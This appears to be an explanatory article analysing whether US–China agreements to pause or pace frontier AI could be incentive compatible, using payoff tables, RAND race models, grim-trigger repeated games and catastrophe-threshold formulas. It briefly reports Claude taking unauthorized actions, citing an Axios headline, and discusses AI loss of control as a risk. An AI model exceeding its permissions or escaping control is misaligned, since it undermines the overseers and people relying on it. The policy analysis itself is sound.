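# Incentive compatibility of international AI safety agreements between rivals

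## What makes an agreement between rivals hold

In an international AI safety agreement, governments promise to limit how they and the companies under their law develop dangerous AI systems. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training frontier models, meaning models at or beyond the limit of current capability. Each government would wonder whether the other had really stopped, because the chips that run existing models for customers can also train new ones. From outside, a data centre that is secretly training a new model may look much like one that is only running existing models. Economists call an agreement incentive compatible if each party does best by complying, given that the others comply. It is an open question whether a pause between these two governments could be incentive compatible.

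In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines a detailed scenario of this kind, "Plan A" by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all intellectual work. They pause in 2035, when their models match top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Both sides need inspections because a state that stops while its rival secretly continues may lose its technological lead. Gan argues that reciprocal restraint addresses that fear only if each country can still act in time when the other cheats.

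The parties to such a deal are governments, which bind companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek through domestic rules. The deal might halt frontier training, cap it, set shared safety standards or require each side to report serious incidents. These measures can also be phased in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes strict limits on frontier development and research, starting with confidence building and transparency and working up to the full restrictions, as arms control has tended to do.

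### No authority above the parties

When one company breaks a contract with another, a court can order it to pay and state officials can collect the money. The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states, but Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025) explain in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* that it can hear a case only when all the parties consent. Two governments could write that consent into an AI treaty, as hundreds of existing treaties do. But if the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, which has the power to enforce the Court's judgments but has never used it.

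The United Nations Security Council would almost certainly never impose sanctions or use force against the United States or China. Under the UN Charter, either decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including those of the permanent members, and both countries are permanent members. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so either government could veto measures against itself.

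According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), proposals for AI agreements handle violations in one of two ways. Some rely, like ordinary treaties, on sanctions or escalation to the UN Security Council, where a dispute between the United States and China would end in a veto. Others would have the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. This needs no third party, but each government would have to give its rival the power to shut down its computing.

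International law still has some force. Garay and colleagues cite research that found full compliance with 80 per cent of the International Court of Justice's decisions between 1946 and 1987, and with 60 per cent from 1987 to 2004, all without the UN Security Council's help. Compliance with the Court's interim orders has been lower, at around half, and has fallen as the Court has taken on more contentious cases. A dispute over who reaches superintelligence first would presumably be among the more contentious.

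Two rivals can have a self-enforcing agreement, one that only their own interests and responses uphold. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, gives the classic account. The agreement lasts only as long as each party believes itself better off continuing than ending it. The parties judge for themselves whether someone has broken the terms, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. A party tempted to cheat therefore weighs the gain against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and ended the agreement. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats the lack of a third-party enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, a textbook of game-theoretic models, makes the more general claim that states agree only to what they want to do anyway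 or what they can enforce on each other by threatening punishment. Kydd's account is a little wider than Telser's because the punishment can be something other than ending the agreement.

### Joining and complying

Signing an agreement and obeying it are separate decisions. For an agreement to hold, each party must be better off joining than staying out (the participation condition) and better off keeping the rules than secretly breaking them (the compliance condition).

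*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, had problems with both participation and compliance. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and took on a target 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above that target and its government had given up on meeting it. Canada missed its target openly, whereas the greater fear with AI is a breach that goes undetected.

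A treaty can also pass both tests by requiring very little, since they are hard to pass only when countries must give something up to comply. Barrett notes that nearly every country had joined the UN's Framework Convention on Climate Change and complied with it perfectly, because it did not require them to reduce their emissions. An AI treaty made up of general principles could do equally well.

Agreements can hold even then. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels ruled that the tariffs broke its rules, but Washington kept them. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs, as the rules allowed, on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, with a US presidential election less than a year away. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The WTO had judged the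 dispute, but the threat that worked came from the European Union. Barrett adds that neither side contemplated leaving the WTO, because both valued membership too much.

Some of the climate literature treats remaining in a treaty as a separate decision from joining it. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* lists incentives to ratify, to remain and to comply. The participation condition must therefore still hold after signing. Unlike cheating, though, open withdrawal gives the rival notice.

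### Four outcomes, with numbers

Gan illustrates both conditions with numbers. Two governments each choose to hold back or advance, so each faces four possible outcomes. Advancing alone (breakout) is worth 3.2 to a government, mutual restraint 2.5, a mutual race 1.0, and holding back while the rival advances (lone restraint) 0.6. Gan computes these from assumed values for survival, strategic control, development costs and the risk of catastrophe. They are not estimates of what either country has at stake.

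| | State B holds back | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | Mutual restraint: A 2.5, B 2.5 | A in lone restraint 0.6, B breaks out 3.2 |
| **State A advances** | A breaks out 3.2, B in lone restraint 0.6 | Mutual race: A 1.0, B 1.0 |

If State B holds back, State A gets 2.5 by holding back and 3.2 by advancing, so it advances. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing, so it advances again. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both end up with 1.0, although each would have received 2.5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by advancing whatever the rival does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This can happen even if neither government is malicious or mistaken. Exchanging promises first does not help, because a promise alone changes none of the four payoffs.

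*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports the common objection that AI agreements would be unstable because each participant would have too strong an incentive to defect and gain an advantage in the race.

Suppose the two governments sign a pause with no inspections. If both kept it, each would get 2.5, compared with 1.0 for staying out, so the pause meets the participation condition. It fails the compliance condition because secretly advancing would bring 3.2. Both governments can work this out before they sign, so they would expect the treaty to end in a race worth 1.0 to each, the same as having no treaty.

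A deal can also fail because the inspections needed to deter cheating cost too much. In Gan's example, two years into a pause, mutual restraint is worth only about 0.7 to each government once both pay for inspections strict enough to make cheating unprofitable. An open race is worth 1.0 to each, so both refuse the deal.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

The game changes if breakout is worth 2.0 in the table instead of 3.2, perhaps because a government that advances alone fears its own system or expects a penalty. If B advances, A still does better by advancing, 1.0 against 0.6. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, 2.5 against 2.0. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side's best reply is to match the other's choice. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can bring down a stag if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave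 and catch a hare alone.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, uses this concept to identify stable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the mutual race is an equilibrium. Either side gains 0.7 by switching from mutual restraint to advance on its own, whereas a side that drops out of the race alone loses 0.4. In the stag hunt, the mutual race is still an equilibrium, because a side that drops out alone loses. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, because a side that breaks out would lose 0.5.

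With two equilibria, the result depends on what each side expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) to A on average, and advancing is worth 2.0*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above four ninths, or about 44 per cent. In the original game, where breakout is worth 3.2, advancing is better by 0.4 + 0.3*p* whatever the value of *p*, so A's gain from cheating increases with its trust in B.

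If the two governments are in a stag hunt, reassurance can do much to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change first, and even that may not be enough. Gan finds that when monitoring is good enough to make compliance worthwhile, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

### Three kinds of distrust

"They will cheat" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Kydd lists mistrust of motives, monitoring problems and changes in power among the main reasons states fail to reach mutually beneficial bargains. In an AI agreement, these become doubts about the rival's intentions, hidden actions and future interests.

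A government that doubts its rival's intentions is unsure which numbers belong in the rival's table. Suppose A values breakout at 2.0 and would hold back with a partner who felt the same, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B values breakout at 3.2. A government with that value advances whatever A does. A therefore cannot put the chance of B's restraint above 40 per cent, which is less than the 44 per cent it needs, so A races, even though B may have had the same preferences as A all along. Assurances do little to remove the doubt, since a government bent on breakout would say the same things as a peaceful one. Acts that require sacrifice can do more. In the late 1980s the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev won over many Western sceptics with a series of withdrawals, often unilateral, that an expansionist would not have made.

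Hidden actions are a different problem. A may know B's interests and still be unable to see what B is doing. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the rules, is meant to solve this. Kydd observes that if states could monitor each other perfectly, there would be no surprise defections, and each could match the other's moves as closely as it liked. Real monitoring is slower and less complete, and a state that discovers a defection late will have restrained itself while its rival did not.

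Even if B is sincere today and inspectors confirm that it is complying, its interests may change. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party cannot bind its future self to a promise that may stop serving its interests. The usual cause is a shift in power. A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to act while it is still strong, which Kydd identifies as the logic of preventive war. A pause in AI training can also shift power, because in Gan's model the chips keep accumulating while the models stop improving. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but a follower that breaks out late in the pause catches up sooner than one that breaks out at the start. Inspectors can report the growing stock of chips, but they cannot tell the leader how the follower will use them.

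## The case that racing pays and agreements will fail

A government that leads in AI but cannot tell how its rival will use a growing stock of chips can race to reach the decisive capability first instead of pausing. Supporters of racing expect the first-mover advantage to be so large that no treaty could make up for losing it. They also expect both governments to see this, so that each would sign a pause either intending to cheat or fearing that the other will.

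Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in 2024. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Aschenbrenner and others claimed that a country with sole possession of powerful AI might escape nuclear deterrence and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across all levers of power indefinitely. The White House titled its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu describe slowing automation as a futile policy goal in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), given the incentives of firms and nations.

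Some of these skeptics support some kinds of agreement. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The skeptics doubt a deal that would require both sides to stop racing.

Another argument for racing is more hopeful. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that AGI might help countries monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. If so, rivals that survive the race could find it easier to reach an agreement afterward than during it.

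### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the US think tank RAND, reduces the argument to four quantities. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first wins and receives *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the winner's AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

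In this model, holding back means proceeding at the ordinary pace with ordinary precautions. AGI arrives whatever the two states do, so the model covers agreements to go carefully but not agreements to stop.

Suppose that *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1.

| Outcome for a state | Expected payoff | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6.0 |
| Breakout | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 6.6 |
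| Mutual race | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5.0 |
| Lone restraint | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3.4 |

A state whose rival holds back will accelerate if breakout pays more than mutual restraint:

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*

Moving the prize terms to one side and the cost to the other gives

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The first bracket is how much accelerating improves the state's chance of winning, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. Here the product is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than the cost of 1, so the state accelerates and gains 0.6.

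If the rival is already accelerating, the state loses *c* whether or not it races, so *c* does not affect the comparison. Racing is better by 1.6 (5.0 against 3.4), and would be even if *c* were 100. Both states race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues conclude that any attempt to coordinate on the slower pace would probably fail.

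The result holds only if the prize is large and speed gives a reasonable chance of winning it. If the cautious state's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the product falls to 0.8 and breakout is no longer worthwhile. The same happens if the loser's payoff rises from 2 to 6. Either change turns the game into a stag hunt, as does a large enough *c*.

The prize may be smaller than Aschenbrenner thought. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a state cannot have a decisive advantage until it reduces the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would take several demanding technical achievements at once. The loser might also do fairly well by copying. In Gan's calibrated example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that being second might even be better than being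 first, in which case the model would no longer give this result.

### Repeated play and the final round

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate if they expect to play it again. In the running example, each state gets 2.5 if both show restraint and 1.0 if both race, while a state that breaks out alone gets 3.2. Suppose the two governments face these payoffs every year, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever cheats, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Compared with continued mutual restraint, a state that cheats gains 0.7 in the first year and loses 1.5 in every later year.

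Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. The later losses are worth 1.5*w*/(1 − *w*) today. They outweigh the gain of 0.7 when *w* is above 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. Even a government that cared a third as much about next year as about this one would comply.

The folk theorem says that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with no known end. If the players know which round is last, cooperation fails. In the last round nobody can punish cheating, so both sides cheat. Since they will race in the last round anyway, the threat of racing can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

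A race to AGI does have an end, though nobody knows the date. Abraham and colleagues therefore build a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round and finish the game. With probability *p* it does not arrive, and the states collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets *C* if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*. Under a grim trigger, restraint is stable when

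*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a party loses by cheating, which starts a permanent race with its shared cost and lower interim returns. The right side is what the party gains before its rival responds, which is better odds if AGI arrives in that round and a higher interim return if it does not.

We can see the deadline's effect by keeping the earlier numbers and adding *C* = 1, *D* = 0.5 and *F* = 1.5, which are also only illustrative.

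| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| 50 per cent | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 80 per cent | 6.25 | 6.6 |

The threat of a permanent race keeps an agreement safe when AGI is probably many rounds away, because a government that cheats gives up a long stream of returns from cooperation. The threat loses most of its force when AGI is likely to arrive before the other side can respond, because the race may already be over. An agreement might therefore hold through the years when it matters least and collapse as AGI gets close. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round. If both governments expected that chance to rise, they would also expect the agreement to break down eventually, and would have less reason to keep it now.

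However, a round in this model is the time a state needs to notice cheating and react. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in the next year but a government can detect and answer a breakout within a month, the chance per round is far lower than 80 per cent and the threat may work. So the pessimistic conclusion depends on slow detection as well as on a decisive final event. Gan's game similarly assumes that a breakout the other side fails to catch in time is permanent, with no later round in which to punish it.

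In the model, accelerating changes who is likely to win but does not bring AGI any sooner, which also favors cooperation. In reality, a state that cheated would probably hope to finish before anyone could respond.

A second RAND model, in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In this model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes competition worse. However, Root also finds that cumulative existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

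### When the lead itself is the prize

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff, but a government worried about its security may also care how well its rival is doing. Catalini and colleagues write a state's security as its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's capability, where *ψ* measures how intense the rivalry is. If one state stops advancing its AI while its rival continues, the rival's capability rises and the first state's security falls. Catalini and colleagues argue that because safety work slows progress, competing states will cut it to the minimum they can get away with.

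Applying the same subtraction to the payoffs in the running example shows how much rivalry harms an agreement. The last column gives the weight the rivals would have to put on the next round for a grim trigger to work.

| *ψ* | Mutual restraint | Breakout | Mutual race | Lone restraint | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.69 |
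| 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | No weight is enough |

At *ψ* = 0.5, breaking out gains a government 1.65 over mutual restraint, up from 0.7, and the benefit of having an agreement halves from 1.5 to 0.75. At *ψ* = 1, the two governments value only the difference between their payoffs. That difference is zero under both mutual restraint and a mutual race, so neither government has any reason to prefer the agreement.

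This may be the most serious difficulty for an agreement between the United States and China, because better information about the technology would not remove it. But the security formula of Catalini and colleagues contains no term for catastrophe. They justify the omission by saying that strategic defeat is an immediate risk while misaligned AI is a prospective one. That is a judgement about what governments fear, and a government that came to see loss of control as equally immediate would not fit the formula. Such a government would also see little benefit in its rival being ruined too.

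### What happens when one side holds back

Even if restraint is good for everyone, it can be difficult for a company or country to start alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development across the whole frontier.

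Companies have since slowed somewhat anyway. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training and releases, though neither was stopping altogether. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

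On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a larger step, a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects including alignment.

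Amodei called a six-week delay to a big training run very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median delay of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research and development continue while the training run waits. As an experiment, Anthropic is also adopting a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout the approach to superintelligence, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work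 by about four.

Anthropic's delay is a weak test of the theory. If Lifland is right, the company gave up much less of its lead than six weeks suggests, so the delay provides little evidence of whether anyone would accept a serious loss of position. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what it gave up. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. A rival government would ask the same about a foreign pause. Anthropic's nearest competitors are also American companies, which Washington could bind by law, whereas it has no such power over China's.

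A country with a lead has some room to slow down alone. In Gan's calibration, a leader six months ahead could halt completely for 12 months before the follower caught up, because the follower could no longer learn from the leader's advances and would have to rely increasingly on its own research. The chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 80 per cent if both countries race and 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, compared with 27 per cent if both pause for that long. These figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, but they suggest that a leader need not race at full speed just because there is no agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

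After those 12 months the follower would overtake. A milder form of lone restraint, a monthly ceiling on risk, can backfire. Gan finds that it lowers the danger from the leader's own programme but raises the global danger if the follower is racing, because the leader slows down late, when the follower is capable enough to draw level. Lifland, who thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, concludes that international coordination is probably necessary because the US lead is much shorter than that. The weakness of lone restraint is therefore a reason to seek an agreement as well as a reason to expect rivals to race.

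### Where the RAND model is fragile

Abraham and colleagues treat the two states as identical, but they note evidence that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about using them. Suppose China would therefore receive 6 from coming second, while the United States would still receive 2. China's side of the condition becomes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the cost of 1, so China would hold back if the United States did. But the United States still accelerates, and China's best reply is to accelerate too, so the race starts even if only one state has enough to gain from winning.

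Differences in belief can have the same effect. The model assumes that both governments agree on the size of the risk. If one puts *c* at 2 and the other at 1, only the first would keep to mutual restraint, and it would have to race too once it understood what the other believed. Convincing only one government of the danger would therefore not prevent a race.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that the incentive to defect grows with the number of actors, *N*, when each bears only about 1/*N* of the harm it causes. This applies more naturally to harms that are divided among the actors than to a catastrophe that would completely ruin every state.

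The assumption most favourable to racing is that the shared cost, *c*, is the same whether one state accelerates or both do. This is why a state facing a racing rival has nothing to lose by joining in. If two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one, joining raises that cost. Suppose *c* is 1 when one state accelerates and 3 when both do. A mutual race is then worth 6 − 3 = 3, while lone restraint is still worth 3.4, so a state would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing. This is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to be the one that advances while the other gives way. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they reach that view while holding *c* fixed.

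Only a large extra danger would deter the second state from racing. With the numbers used here, its entry must add more than 1.6 to its losses, because racing raises its expected prize by that much. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe rises from 20 to 40 per cent when a second state joins the race, and that state still does better by joining.

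## The case that a shared catastrophe makes restraint pay

Several writers accept that superintelligence would be an enormous prize but still think a selfish government should hold back if its rival does, because the winner of the race might not survive. Grace (2026) puts this mildly in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, saying that going fast is not clearly good, even for someone who is selfish. If they are right, the United States and China may be in a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma of the RAND model.

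Some heads of AI companies have suggested that they would favor a pause if their rivals paused too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Hassabis answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

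### How winning could be ruinous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of the case for racing, which are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these premises are true, a race exposes even the winner to three dangers.

The first is war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, so a rival that sees it coming has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike and hope the war stays small. A rival that did not understand what superintelligence would mean would have no reason to attack, but it would not be racing either, so the leader would have no need to beat it. The leader could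 try secrecy, but a project of this size is hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have enough of a lead to slow down for safety.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that the premises make it worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm any military could also overwhelm the country that built it. If rivals are close behind, the advantage can be decisive only if capabilities improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control them.

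The third is that the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in their own country. A US project meant to protect liberal democracy might end it. This seems the weakest of the three reasons for governments to hold back, because the officials who decide whether to race may expect to be the people in charge.

The argument works best against those who are most convinced that the first-mover advantage would be decisive. Someone who expects AI to change military power gradually can reject that premise and has less reason to fear a preventive war or a sudden loss of control, but also has less reason to race. Even if the premises are true, war may not follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over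 seemingly harmless research.

### How much trust the argument needs

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for breakout, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for lone restraint. With these numbers, a government does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race.

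That reason is not quite right, because the trust required depends on how much a government loses by breaking out alone, compared with how much it loses by holding back alone. If breakout were worth 9.5 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be ten times as good as a mutual race, but a government would have to be two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

In another of their examples, restraint requires far more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival builds, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that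 China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and concentrated power, so the case for restraint seems to depend on those risks as well as on loss of control.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar game in a different way, by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and changing one payoff at a time. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

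| | Mutual restraint | Breakout | Mutual race | Lone restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Making a mutual race worse for both sides leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, so telling governments that an arms race is dangerous for everyone is not enough. For restraint to be worthwhile, racing ahead alone must also be less attractive than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead might not bring domination.

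In their last row, a government whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it holds back or breaks out, so the slightest doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation has its own benefits, such as joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. If those benefits raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 4, a government would hold back when it was more than 50 per cent sure its rival would too.

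### How likely catastrophe has to be

A simple model shows how likely a catastrophe must be before restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. If nobody builds superintelligence, each state gets 0. A state that builds it first and keeps control gets *W*. With probability *p* the winner loses control, and every state loses *D*. If the rival is holding back, breakout is worth

(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

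on average. A state does better to hold back when this is less than 0, which rearranges to

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, its probability has to exceed 50 per cent for a government to prefer mutual restraint. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. So a government that thinks catastrophe unlikely can still prefer restraint, provided it thinks catastrophe would be much worse than winning would be good.

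The cost of losing the race does not appear in the formula, because there is no race to lose if the rival is holding back. But it does affect how sure a government must be that its rival is holding back before restraint becomes the better choice. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing costs 1 and doom costs 9. At an 11 per cent chance of doom, just past the threshold, the government would need to be about 90 per cent sure. At 20 per cent it would need to be 44 per cent sure, and at 30 per cent only 26 per cent. If losing cost 3 instead of 1, the figure at a 20 per cent chance of doom would rise from 44 to 62 per cent.

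As in the RAND model, a second racer adds no danger, so a state whose rival is racing always does better to race too, unless catastrophe is certain. Suppose instead that both systems get built and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control, which makes the chance that at least one escapes 36 per cent. If losing is again worth −1, a state whose rival is racing can expect −3.2 from racing and −2.6 from holding back, so it would hold back. However, this requires that the winner cannot or does not shut down the loser's programme, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive first-mover advantage.

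### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues build a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and four other quantities describe the situation:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *a*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *a*, so at *a* = 1 the winner takes everything.
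- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A *C* of 4 means that catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, meaning no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races moves faster, but its safety level, *s*, is 0.85, so there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*.

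Each state has two thresholds. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state pauses in reply to a pause if

*C* ≥ [*a*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^−*B*) × *r* − 1

and it pauses even in reply to racing if

*C* ≥ [*sa*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *r* − 1

Depending on where *C* falls for the leader and the laggard, Roussel and colleagues get four "worlds".

| World | What happens |
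|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race, and this is the only stable outcome |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause |

If two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all race with *a* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1, then *r* = 0.5 and *B* = 1.5. Racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5, raising its chance from 50 to 82 per cent. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

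Below 1.6 the two states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9 both pause. The payoffs at three values of *C* show the game changing:

| *C* | Mutual restraint | Breakout | Mutual race | Lone restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third, lone restraint is slightly better than a mutual race, so each state pauses whatever the other does. Across the middle range, the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause falls from 79 per cent at *C* = 2 to 31 per cent at *C* = 4 and 3 per cent at *C* = 8.

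A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. If a safe loser keeps 0.3 of the prize (*a* = 0.7), they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because a state gains less by winning and the danger is the same. More technological uncertainty also lowers them. At *σ* = 0.2, with the winner again taking everything, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by only 2.1.

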